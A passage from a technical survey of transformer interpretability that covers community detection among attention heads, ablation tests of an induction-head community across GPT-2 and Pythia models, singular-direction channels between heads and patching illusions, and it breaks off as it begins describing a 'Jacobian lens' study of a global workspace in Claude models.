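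Suppose heads 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, heads 4, 5 and 6 form another, and one link joins head 3 to head 4. The graph has seven links and fourteen link ends.

| Division | Links inside groups | Expected by chance | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 6/7 | (7/14)² + (7/14)² = 0.50 | 0.36 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} | 5/7 | (4/14)² + (10/14)² = 0.59 | 0.12 |
| One block | 7/7 | 1 | 0 |
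| Six blocks of one head | 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

The two triangles score highest. A single block scores zero because it contains every link both in the graph and by chance.

### Louvain and spectral clustering

A model with 144 heads has far too many possible divisions to try them all. The Louvain algorithm, which Vincent Blondel and colleagues published in 2008, searches for a good one from the bottom up:

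1. It puts every node in a group of its own.
2. It goes through the nodes in random order and moves each to the neighbouring group that raises *Q* most, until no move raises *Q*.
3. It turns each group into a single node, adds up the links between groups, and repeats the second step on this smaller graph.

When a node *i* that is alone joins a group *C*, the change in *Q* is

$$\Delta Q = \frac{k_{iC}}{m} - \frac{k_i K_C}{2m^2}$$

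where *m* is the number of links in the graph, *k<sub>iC</sub>* is the number between *i* and *C*, *k<sub>i</sub>* is the number that *i* has in total, and *K<sub>C</sub>* is the number of link ends in *C*. In the example, once heads 1 and 2 are together, head 3 raises *Q* by 2/7 − 12/98 = 0.16 if it joins them, and by only 1/7 − 9/98 = 0.05 if it joins head 4. Merging the two finished triangles would lower *Q* by 0.36, so the algorithm stops there.

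Spectral clustering works differently. It gives each node *i* a number *f<sub>i</sub>* so that strongly linked nodes get similar numbers, by making

$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2$$

as small as possible, where *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight of the link. Giving every node the same number would make the sum zero, so the algorithm requires the numbers to average zero and fixes their overall size. For the six heads the solution is proportional to 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1, and the sign separates the triangles. To find more groups, the algorithm computes several such lists, which are eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Each node's numbers then serve as its coordinates, and a standard procedure, *k*-means, groups nodes that lie close together. The analyst has to choose the number of groups in advance, whereas Louvain arrives at a number by itself.

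### Choices that change the blocks

An analyst who starts from the same measurements can get different blocks by changing any of four settings.

**Edge weights.** Wang weights the link between two heads by how many of the three types of composition passed selection, from 1 to 3. A pair of heads with two modest connections therefore gets a higher weight than a pair with one very strong connection. Weighting by the coupling coefficient would sometimes reverse this.

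Wang's graph doesn't record which head writes and which reads, so a head that writes to many others looks the same as one that reads from many. A directed version of *Q* distinguishes the two by multiplying the writer's outgoing links by the reader's incoming links in the chance term. Neither version accounts for heads in the same layer never being able to feed each other. The chance term still includes expected links between them, so *Q* penalises putting them in the same group and favours groups that spread over many layers.

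In spectral clustering, the analyst sets the number of groups directly. In modularity methods, it depends on a resolution parameter γ that multiplies *a<sub>s</sub>*², and raising γ produces smaller groups. Reichardt and Bornholdt advise always reporting γ, which is 1 in the formula above.

Louvain visits the nodes in random order, so it can produce different divisions with different random seeds. Spectral clustering can also vary with the seed because its *k*-means step starts from random positions.

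### Five communities in GPT-2 small

In GPT-2 small, 133 of the 144 heads form one connected graph with 717 links. The Louvain algorithm divided these heads into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19. The other 11 heads are not in any of these communities, and the graph leaves out the MLPs.

Wang ran the algorithm with ten seeds. Nine runs gave five communities and one gave six. The adjusted Rand index between the original grouping and the other nine averaged 0.84, with a minimum of 0.67. This index measures how well two groupings agree on which pairs belong together, and is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. All five induction heads were in the same community in every run, along with two of the three mover heads that copy a name in the sentence-completion circuit. The core of this community is stable, but some heads near its edge move to other communities between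 runs.

Each community spans at least eight of the twelve layers, so the communities do not coincide with layers. However, this spread is weak evidence of organisation, because nineteen heads drawn at random would come from about ten layers on average.

The modularity of the division is 0.283, which has to be compared with what chance produces. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* shows that random graphs can score highly too. Links fall a little more densely in some places by accident, and there are so many possible divisions that a search will find one that exploits these accidents. For a large random graph of *N* nodes in which any two have a link with probability *p*, Reichardt and Bornholdt derive an expected score of

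$$Q \approx 0.97\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

and find that it is highest with five groups. With 133 nodes and 717 links, *p* is 0.082 and the formula gives 0.28. Both the modularity of GPT-2's head graph and its number of communities are thus about what a random graph of the same size and density would produce.

The formula is only a rough guide for such a small graph. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* shows that the chance score falls when some nodes have many more links than others, and some heads in GPT-2's early layers do write to a large number of readers. Unequal link weights raise the chance score. An analyst could estimate it more directly by shuffling the links many times, keeping each head's number of links and allowing only pairs in different layers, and running Louvain on every shuffled graph. Comparing the communities with random groupings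 of the real graph would be too easy a test, because Louvain selects its grouping for a high score.

### Removing the induction community

The better evidence for one of these communities comes from an ablation. Wang gave the model a start token, 128 random tokens and then an exact copy of the same 128, in 32 different versions. The model can predict the second half only by copying from the first. If ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> is the loss on the token after position *t*, the induction gain is the average loss on the first half minus the average loss on the second:

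$$G = \operatorname{mean}_{t\,\in\,\text{first half}}\,\ell_t \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{t\,\in\,\text{second half}}\,\ell_t$$

In GPT-2 small, the losses are 12.61 and 0.21 nats (natural-logarithm units), so the gain *G* is 12.40 nats. An ablation that leaves a gain of *G*′ destroys a fraction 1 − *G*′/*G* of the original gain.

Wang fixed the output of each head in a set at its average, then did the same for five random control sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Matching by layer is necessary because removing heads from some layers does more damage than removing them from others, regardless of what the heads do.

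| Heads removed | Number | Gain destroyed | Median control | Highest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five known induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other 24 members | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| All members except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Removing the whole community raised the loss on the second half to 11.76, close to the 12.41 on the first half, so the model had almost stopped copying. Its loss on ordinary text rose by 0.51.

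Removing the group's 25 members that are not induction heads destroys more of the gain than removing the induction heads, which shows what the grouping adds to earlier knowledge. Wang attributes this to redundancy, similar to that of the backup heads in the sentence-completion circuit. But removing only the 24 of these members other than L4H11 does less damage than removing one of their random control sets, and the 24 matter a great deal only when L4H11 is removed too.

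The controls do not establish how much of this depends on the community's exact boundary. The controls for the whole community contain no induction heads and no L4H11, so any group that included these six heads would have stood out in comparison. A stricter control would remove the five induction heads and L4H11 together with 24 random heads from the same layers. If that destroyed much less than 94.7 per cent, there would be good reason to include the other members in the block.

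Wang tested only this one of the five communities, because its function was already known. The same procedure produced the following results on five more models, with newly drawn controls for GPT-2 small.

| Model | Community size | Five induction heads | Whole community | Controls matched by layer | Controls matched by size only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
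| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 medium gives the clearest replication. Its five strongest induction heads have little effect by themselves, while the community of 47 accounts for nearly all of the gain and the controls for almost none. Pythia-160m also supports the result, though its community contains only three of the five strongest induction heads and its layer-matched controls do considerable damage.

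The results for the other three models are harder to use. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads destroys the gain almost as thoroughly as removing the community, and Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence. In GPT-2 large, the community contains a quarter of all heads, and removing it adds 4.8 nats to the loss on ordinary text. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 heads, or 43 per cent of the total. They make up more than half the heads in each of 17 layers, so the layer-matched controls had to reuse 222 of them. The size-matched controls show that the remaining heads are not needed for copying, but an analyst who has isolated a block of 443 heads still has most of the work to do.

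### Edges from co-activation

An analyst can run the model on a corpus and link components that are active on the same inputs, instead of reading edges from the weights. The two kinds of edge have different meanings and are prone to different errors.

| | Edges from weights | Edges from co-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The writer's directions match the reader's unusually well | Both components tend to be active on the same inputs |
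| Corpus | None | Results can change with the text |
| Direction | Known | Unknown |
| Typical error | A channel that real text never uses | Two components that respond to a common cause but never communicate |

Co-activation can link two heads in the same layer that do the same job, which a direct writer-to-reader edge cannot. But it can also link heads that have no effect on the prediction, so Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, used co-activation only to propose groups, then tested the groups by ablating them. Xu studied two ordinary ("dense") models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and a mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 64 alternative MLPs ("experts") in each layer.

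The procedure adapts a method that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) applied to learned features. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight of every head at one position. A head scored *s<sub>i</sub>* = +1 on the texts where this weight was above the head's own median, and −1 on the rest. The next step was to fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

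$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big)$$

The coupling *J<sub>ij</sub>* measures how strongly heads *i* and *j* agree after accounting for all the other heads. If head A drives both B and C, then B and C will be correlated, but *J<sub>BC</sub>* can be near zero because their couplings to A account for the correlation. The model can't separate out a common cause this way if it is an MLP or a property of the text, since neither is among the model's variables.

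Xu applied spectral clustering to the absolute values of *J* and picked one group from each clustering. To ablate a group, Xu set the outputs of its heads to zero. Five random sets of heads of the same size served as controls.

| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | Average change for controls | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic induction | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −0.75 |
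| Pythia 1B, synthetic induction | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | not given |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −17.4 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −6.8 |
| OLMoE, texts used to find the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.7 |
| OLMoE, other texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +1.2 |

All four groups in the dense models did more damage than any of their controls. Xu counts them all as passes, though the passes vary a great deal in strength.

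The synthetic induction tests are weak because the models could not do the task. Before the ablation, OLMo got only 20 of 2,000 answers right, or 1 per cent. Its loss was 9.47 nats, whereas GPT-2 small's loss on repeated random tokens is 0.21. Making wrong predictions worse does not show that the heads perform induction. On either model, the damage from the ablation was also only about two standard deviations above the controls.

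On natural text, the accuracy of both models fell sharply, and OLMo's loss was 36 standard deviations above the controls. That figure is so high in large part because the five controls happened to differ very little. Judged by rank alone, a random set would come out above all five controls one time in six, so the test can't support a stronger claim than that. The comparison may also favour the groups, which lie in the first two layers of OLMo and the first four of Pythia, because Xu describes drawing controls from the same layers for the synthetic tests but not for the natural-text tests. In the synthetic OLMo test, where all the controls came from layer 0, their effects on the loss varied by about 0.7 nats, compared with 0.04 on natural text.

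For Pythia on natural text, Xu relies mainly on a third measure, the logit of the correct token, which fell by 3.0 while the loss hardly changed. The proposed explanation is that later layers repair most of the damage. But the loss is

$$\ell = \log \sum_v e^{z_v} - z_{\text{correct}}$$

so if the correct token's logit *z* fell by 3.0 and the loss rose by 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. Most of the drop was therefore common to the correct token and its competitors, and it barely changed the average log-probability of the right answer. The fall in accuracy from 27.9 to 21.1 per cent is better evidence that this group matters.

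The procedure is also not fully unsupervised, because it relies on existing labels for the heads, such as "previous-token". Xu tried five settings for the number of groups and kept the one that agreed best with these labels, which also helped determine which group to ablate. The labels describe where a head attends, which does not always indicate what it contributes. Early in Pythia's training, for example, removing heads with a sharp previous-token pattern did not reduce accuracy.

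Co-activation is also of limited use for a partition, because a partition needs components with stable roles and the co-activation groups changed with the type of text. On the same model, the groups from synthetic text and those from natural text had almost nothing in common, with an adjusted Rand index between 0.00 and 0.15.

### A convincing cluster that the model did not need

In OLMoE, clustering on natural text produced groups that agreed with the labels no better than chance. Xu suspected that different texts used different experts and so produced different attention patterns, which cancelled out when pooled. Sorting the texts into four sets by the experts they activated restored the agreement in one set, to an index of 0.191. Ten random splits of the texts reached 0.085 on average and 0.151 at most, so the structure was probably real.

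Removing the resulting group of 22 heads nevertheless improved the loss, and did so by more on texts that had not been used to find the group. Accuracy barely changed. The correct token's logit fell by 1.5 on the original texts, but that drop is as ambiguous here as in Pythia. Xu concludes that the heads mostly add noise at these positions, and that finding statistical structure in a model's activity does not show that the model uses it.

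That conclusion does not depend on any special property of mixture-of-experts models, and testing one such model with one way of sorting texts is not enough to show that they generally differ from dense models. Removing random heads also improved the loss on natural text in the dense models, but removing the OLMoE group improved the loss much more than removing its controls did.

### Testing groups on new text

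Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, used a stronger signal than co-activation and a stricter test. They estimated each MLP neuron's effect on the predicted token in Llama-3.1-8B by multiplying the neuron's activation by the derivative of the token's log-probability with respect to that activation. They linked two neurons if both ranked among the top five in their layers by this estimate on unusually many of ten million prompts, so a neuron that is active but irrelevant to the prediction gets few links.

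They grouped the neurons with Leiden, a successor to Louvain, at six resolutions, and kept groups of up to 128. On new prompts a group had to pass three tests, each within the same set of layers:

- removing the group changes the prediction substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7);
- removing nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers also changes it by at least 0.7;
- keeping the group while removing the others changes it by at most 0.2.

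The tests leave intact a few neurons that are important on more than a fifth of all prompts. The last test, which neither Wang nor Xu applied, shows that the group alone is enough to reproduce what those layers contribute.

One group consists of six neurons, one in each of six layers, which make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing them gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an". Keeping only these six and four of the spared neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave 0.053. On a sample of prompts where the group had passed, removing any one of the six made almost no difference.

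Groups of this kind, pooled from six resolutions, explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, against 3 per cent for a random baseline. No single resolution exceeded 5.7 per cent, but pooling lets groups overlap. Shilov and colleagues report that the groups are sensitive to the discovery data and the resolution, and that the method covers only the last token position. The method produces well-tested candidate blocks, but they leave out most of the model.

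### A checklist for accepting a block

Before treating a proposed group as a block, an analyst should check that:

1. The division has a higher *Q* than the same algorithm finds in shuffled graphs, where each component keeps its number of links and only pairs that could communicate get one.
2. The group reappears with other random seeds and nearby resolutions and, if the edges come from activity, with other text. Components that change groups between runs should count as undecided.
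3. The choice of group and of every setting was final before the ablation, and the ablation uses new inputs.
4. The intact model performs the task well.
5. Replacing the group's outputs by their averages lowers accuracy and raises the loss on the task, by clearly more than on unrelated text.
6. The damage exceeds that of at least 19 random sets with the same number of components in each layer, which is the fewest that can give a *p*-value of 0.05.
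7. If the group contains components already known to matter, it also does more damage than those components together with random ones.
8. Keeping the group while ablating the other components in its layers preserves the behaviour.
9. Removing the other proposed blocks does less damage to this task, and each of them has a task of its own that it damages more.

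## Finding the directions that carry a signal

A selected edge between two heads shows that one could send a signal to the other. The analyst still has to find the directions that carry the signal and work out how it changes what the receiving head does.

### From a pair of components to a direction

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the writer's output matrix into rank-one parts with a singular value decomposition, *W* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> σ<sub>*k*</sub>*u<sub>k</sub>v<sub>k</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>.
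2. Score each part against the reader's input matrix *R*.
3. Intervene on the parts that score far above the rest. Setting σ<sub>*k*</sub> to zero removes a part. Replacing the writer's output with α*u<sub>k</sub>* and varying the number α shows what different strengths of the signal do.
4. Measure the reader's attention and the model's prediction, then repeat the intervention with other parts of the same head and with random heads.

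The split helps because the coupling coefficient of a single part has a simple form, in which the singular value cancels:

$$C_k = \frac{\lVert R\,u_k \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert_F}, \qquad C^2 = \sum_k q_k\, C_k^2$$

Here *q<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the writer's squared weight that lies on part *k*. The score of a whole head is an average over as many as 64 parts, so one excellent match may barely raise it. Suppose a part holds 1 per cent of the weight and has *C<sub>k</sub>*² = 0.1, while all the other parts are at the chance value of 0.0013. That part scores 77 times the chance value, but the whole head scores less than twice the chance value.

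### The inhibition signal

Merullo and colleagues developed this procedure on connections already known from the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. Four inhibition heads in that circuit (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) alter the query of the mover head L9H9, which then attends less to the repeated name. The inhibition score measures this effect as L9H9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name.

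In each inhibition head, one or two parts accounted for most of the effect. Removing the best-matching part from a single head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14 per cent, though in L7H3 it made little difference. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the best-matching part of every inhibition head, the score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, so four directions preserved nearly half of the effect. When they instead kept only the part with the largest singular value in each head, the score fell to 0.04. Here too, the parts that matter are not the ones with the largest singular values.

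To find out what the signal represents, the analysts replaced the whole output of L8H10 with multiples of one part's write vector. They used 200 prompts, half with the right name first and half with it second. The mover head avoided the first name when the multiple was negative and the second name when it was positive. So the signal represents the order of the names, not their identity or their role in the sentence. Nothing in the replacement output came from the prompt, because the vector came from the weights and the analysts chose the multiple. Random heads and parts outside the channel did not have this effect.

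The channel into the inhibition heads is slightly wider, with two dimensions. The duplicate-token head L3H0 affects these heads through value composition, and two of its 64 parts match them far better than the rest. The two corresponding directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well on long sequences of random tokens. Adding a vector from the plane they span to the residual stream at one of the names, just before the inhibition heads, also changed which name the mover head avoided.

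The one link through key composition that they examined, from L4H11 to L5H5, showed no such channel. Franco and Crovella offer a reason in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024): a head that checks whether two tokens are identical should respond along most or all of its singular directions. Induction heads do this kind of check, but other links through key composition may use only a few directions.

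A high score does not show what a part does. One part of head L8H3 matches the mover head's input strongly, but removing it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. In a separate test with 84 verb-noun pairs, L8H3 attended to an earlier noun such as "pork" much more from "eat" than from "drink". Merullo and colleagues suspect that the head marks relevant context for the mover head to copy. But when they added its direction to the stream, the mover head's attention rose only slightly on average, and inconsistently across texts.

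### Position in a list

The signal that distinguishes the first name from the second might be a special case of a signal that picks out an item in a longer list. On ordinary web text, the inhibition heads are most active in lists and other places where repetition would be wrong. Merullo and colleagues therefore built a task in which the model reads a list of *N* objects, then reads *N* − 1 of them in a different order, and has to name the missing one. They wrote 250 prompts for each *N* from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small becomes less accurate as the list grows and tends to name the last object whether or not it is the missing one.

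With more than two items, varying one inhibition part moved the mover head's attention only to the first or the last item. Merullo and colleagues then varied three parts together, one each from L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, and recorded which item the mover head attended to most at each point of this three-dimensional space. Each item had its own region, and the regions for the middle items were wedges between those for the first and last. At around nine or ten items, the wedges became thin and began to break up.

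Setting the three parts to values from the correct item's region raised accuracy on three objects from 64 to 86 per cent. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51 per cent, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with four. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the model makes errors on long lists because too many items crowd a small space.

The gains alone are weak support for this account, because the analysts used the position of the correct answer to choose the region. The remaining failures are better evidence, because even with the right position supplied, the model missed about half of the eight-object lists, as it would if the channel could not separate that many items. But the mover head compares this signal with marks in the keys of the listed items, and the regions would break up in the same way if those marks were too similar. Larger OPT and Pythia models also lose accuracy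 on longer lists, though more slowly, and nobody has established that the cause is the same.

### When a patch uses a path that the model does not

Patching a few directions, unlike patching a whole component, can change the model's behaviour through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues described this risk in 2024 as an interpretability illusion.

A stream with two coordinates is enough to show how this happens. The first coordinate is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but the reader ignores it. The reader responds only to the second coordinate, which is 0 on every input. Number therefore has no effect on the reader. Suppose an analyst patches along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2, inserting the value from a plural input *x*′ = (−1, 0) into a run on a singular input *x* = (1, 0):

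$$\tilde{x} = x + v\,v^\top(x' - x) = (1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1)$$

The second coordinate is now −1, and the reader responds. The difference between the inputs came from the first coordinate, and the patch copied it into the second, which had been dormant. The analyst would wrongly conclude that *v* carries grammatical number to the reader. A search for the direction with the largest effect can easily find a mixed direction like *v*.

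The control is to split *v* according to what the reader can receive. If *P* projects onto the directions that the reader's input matrix responds to, then

$$v = Pv + (I-P)v$$

and the analyst patches along each piece separately. In the example, *Pv* points along the second coordinate. The two inputs have the same value there, so the patch changes nothing. The other piece points along the first coordinate, which the reader ignores. An effect that vanishes for both pieces is an illusion, whereas a real channel keeps most of its effect when the analyst patches along *Pv* alone.

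Two checks that take less work support the same conclusion. Replacing the whole vector *x* with *x*′ has no effect in the example, so a direction that has a larger effect when patched alone is suspect. The patched value of −1 also never occurs on a real input. The main control needs a particular reader, because the later components of a transformer together respond to nearly every direction, which leaves almost nothing for *I* − *P* to isolate.

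Merullo and colleagues addressed the illusion by patching their inhibition directions between minimally different prompts. The patch removed 97.5 per cent of the logit difference between the two names and changed the prediction to the other name in 35 per cent of cases. For a direction that Makelov and colleagues optimised for this purpose, the figures were 111.5 and 45.1 per cent, and for their baseline they were −8 and 0 per cent. The inhibition directions therefore strongly affect the prediction, but an illusory direction can do so too. The edits to the weights are more convincing because they only remove vectors that the inhibition heads wrote, so they cannot push the stream along a direction that no head was using. Patching only the part of each direction that L9H9's query can receive would test directly whether their effect is illusory.

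### Later evidence on singular directions

Merullo and colleagues replicated the basic result in Pythia-160m, where one inhibition head sends its signal to a mover head mainly through a single part. They could not compute query and key scores for that model, because rotary embeddings rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* avoids this problem by applying the rotations to the token vectors instead, which leaves one QK matrix per head to decompose.

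The method it introduces, ACC++, defines each candidate signal as what one earlier component writes along one singular direction of the reading head's QK matrix. ACC++ removes candidates one by one, starting with those that have the largest estimated effect on an attention weight, until the weight falls below a threshold. With the setting used for the name task, the threshold for a position that can attend to 15 tokens is 2.5/15, or about 0.17.

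Most of the signals the method selected in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and Gemma-2 2B used a single direction, and ablating them changed performance on the name task much more than ablating random signals did. This supports the idea that channels are narrow, including in Gemma-2 2B, which is newer and larger than the models Merullo and colleagues studied. The result probably understates the channels' width, though, because the method stops once it has removed enough to break the attention, and further directions may carry the same information.

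ACC++ also complicates the account of what the inhibition signal represents. In GPT-2 small, the signals entering L9H9's query for the two orders of names have negative cosine similarity. When the right name comes second, the automatically generated descriptions of the signals refer to the second item in a parallel pair. When it comes first, they refer to more general cues about parallel or repeated structure. The paper treats these as different mechanisms. However, signals along a single line would also have negative cosine similarity if the two orders put them on opposite sides of zero, as Merullo and colleagues found, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The descriptions are only suggestive, because one language model wrote them and another judged them, and in Gemma-2 2B only 31 per cent of signals had a description that passed a test against random text.

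The directions between the same two heads can also change with the language of the prompt. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the name task shared components, but some of their signals differed. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. A channel measured only on English text may therefore be incomplete.

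None of this explains why an SVD should find meaningful directions at all, since it forces them to be at right angles. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied the question in a small model whose features they could observe. They trained an attention head to attend whenever the query contained a feature *x*<sub>1</sub> and the key contained a feature *y*<sub>1</sub>. They prove that training then gives a QK matrix with a single part, whose query direction is

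$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad \Sigma_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

where the sum covers all the features that can appear in the query. If these features are spread evenly, *u*<sub>1</sub> points exactly along *x*<sub>1</sub>. Otherwise it tilts away from directions that other features crowd. What an SVD recovers is thus the best detector for a feature, which may differ from the direction along which the feature itself lies.

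When the head had to recognise several pairs of features, training moved those features towards right angles with one another, and all twenty pairs in one experiment lined up with singular directions. The alignment also held fairly well when the features were spread unevenly, with an average cosine above 0.75 even when the unevenness was close to the highest level estimated for GPT-2. The theory is weakest when a head recognises more pairs than it has dimensions, because some features then share a direction.

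In real models, Franco and colleagues could test only a consequence of alignment. They took the attention score of one token minus the average score of the others and split the difference over the singular directions. For the heads of the name-completion circuit in Pythia-160m, one to four directions were typically enough to reach the full difference, often ones with small singular values. The contributions became much less concentrated when they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, so a few dominant singular values do not explain the result. The count can be too low, because it is the size of the smallest set of contributions that reaches the total. If the contributions are 5, −4, 3 and −3, the total is 1 and a single direction reaches it, although all four matter.

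### How wide the measured channels are

The available estimates of width range from one direction to about seventy.

| Signal | Model | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| From one inhibition head to the mover head (Merullo and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | 1 |
| From the duplicate-token head to an inhibition head (Merullo and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | 2 |
| Position of an item in a list (Merullo and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | 3 |
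| Difference in one head's attention scores (Franco and colleagues) | Pythia-160m | typically 1 to 4 |
| Task information from examples in the prompt (Tang and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | about 70 |

The last figure comes from Tang and colleagues (2026). According to Wang's summary, they patched subspaces aligned with the answer labels and found that about 70 dimensions carried most of the effect. Llama-3-8B's stream has 4,096 dimensions, so even this subspace takes up less than 2 per cent of it.

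The rows measure different things. Each narrow channel connects one head to another, and most belong to a task with only two possible answers, which one number can distinguish. The subspace in Llama may combine signals from many writers to many readers. A block contains many heads, so the channel between two blocks is probably closer in width to the last row than to the first. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi needed 8.7 per cent of GPT-2 small's singular directions to approximate its predictions on the name task, which suggests that the narrow links between individual heads together use many more directions than any one link does.

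### Two directions for a whole model

Wang asks which directions matter to the model as a whole. Reader-writer PCA, the method he uses, takes the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, together with the embedding and unembedding matrices. With each matrix *X* arranged so that its columns are stream vectors, the pooled matrix is

$$S = \sum_X \frac{X X^\top}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}$$

For a unit vector *v*, *v*<sup>⊤</sup>*Sv* is the sum of its squared coupling coefficients with all these matrices. The leading eigenvectors of *S* are therefore the directions that heads read and write most. Wang selects the two of the first ten whose coupling to position is strongest relative to their coupling to token embeddings, on the grounds that induction depends on position. GPT-2 has a matrix of position vectors for this comparison, but Pythia does not. Wang estimates one for Pythia from the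 average activations at each position of random sequences, so the selection there depends on activations as well as weights.

Wang then deletes the two directions from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding, replacing *x* with *x* − *VV*<sup>⊤</sup>*x*, where the columns of *V* are the two directions. The table gives the share of the induction gain (the benefit from seeing a random sequence twice) that each deletion removes, and then the rise in loss, in nats, on ordinary text. Activation PCA deletes the two directions along which the activations vary most, and position PCA deletes the two along which the position vectors vary most.

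| Model | Reader-writer PCA | Activation PCA | Position PCA | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / +1.6 | 87.4% / +7.0 | 31.3% / +0.4 | 0.2% / +0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / +3.4 | 88.5% / +7.7 | 2.3% / +0.1 | 1.3% / +0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / +1.3 | 86.6% / +3.4 | 2.0% / +0.0 | 0.1% / +0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% / +8.1 | 42.0% / +3.8 | 32.1% / +4.2 | 3.0% / +0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / +9.7 | 78.0% / +7.2 | 87.9% / +6.5 | 0.2% / +0.0 |
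| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / +8.6 | 84.5% / +8.2 | 68.1% / +9.3 | 0.2% / +0.0 |

Reader-writer PCA is the only method in the table that destroys between 82 and 96 per cent of the gain in all six models. The rule for choosing directions also matters, since deleting the two leading eigenvectors without regard to position destroyed only 46 per cent of the gain in Pythia-160m.

The rise in ordinary loss makes the Pythia results hard to interpret. A model that gave each of about 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats, so a rise of 8 to 10 nats leaves little of the model's ability to predict text. A model this damaged cannot copy either, whatever the deleted directions normally carry. In Pythia-2.8B, position PCA destroys slightly more of the gain and does less damage to ordinary text.

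The results for GPT-2 are more informative. Activation PCA destroys slightly more of the gain than reader-writer PCA in the medium and large models, but it does more unrelated damage, raising the ordinary loss more than twice as much in all three models. Removing the 30-head induction community from GPT-2 small destroyed 94.7 per cent of the gain and added only 0.51 nats to the ordinary loss, so the community is a more specific target than the reader-writer directions.

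Wang also points out that the loss on the first, unrepeated half of the random sequence hardly changes in GPT-2 small, rising from 12.56 to 12.84 nats. This is a weak check on general damage, because the intact model already does worse on random tokens than uniform guessing would. A fairer comparison would delete only a fraction β of each pair of directions,

$$x \;\to\; x - \beta\, V V^\top x$$

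choose β so that every method raises the loss on ordinary text by the same small amount, and then compare how much of the induction gain each one destroys.

Deleting a direction can also produce a version of the patching illusion. In the two-coordinate example, removing the diagonal direction from (1, 0) leaves (½, −½), which again disturbs the dormant coordinate. Because Wang removes the two directions for every component at once, one cannot tell from the result which writers and readers use them for induction. To isolate the channel between two particular blocks, an analyst would subtract only what the first block writes along these directions, and only from the second block's input.

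## The J-space as a candidate global channel

Most of the narrow channels researchers have measured connect one attention head to another and carry a signal for one kind of task. A model might also have a single format that many components write and many others read. An analyst could then map one shared channel instead of thousands of separate ones.

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes the human brain in this way. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, summarise it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). In their summary, the brain has many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. At any moment a small part of their output enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. The workspace has limited capacity, so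 contents compete for entry, and they enter suddenly rather than gradually. It is a theory of conscious access, but a network could have specialised processors, limited capacity and broadcast whether or not it was conscious.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and on Opus 4.5.

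### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put the contents of the workspace into words, so Gurnee and colleagues searched for stream directions that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has four steps:

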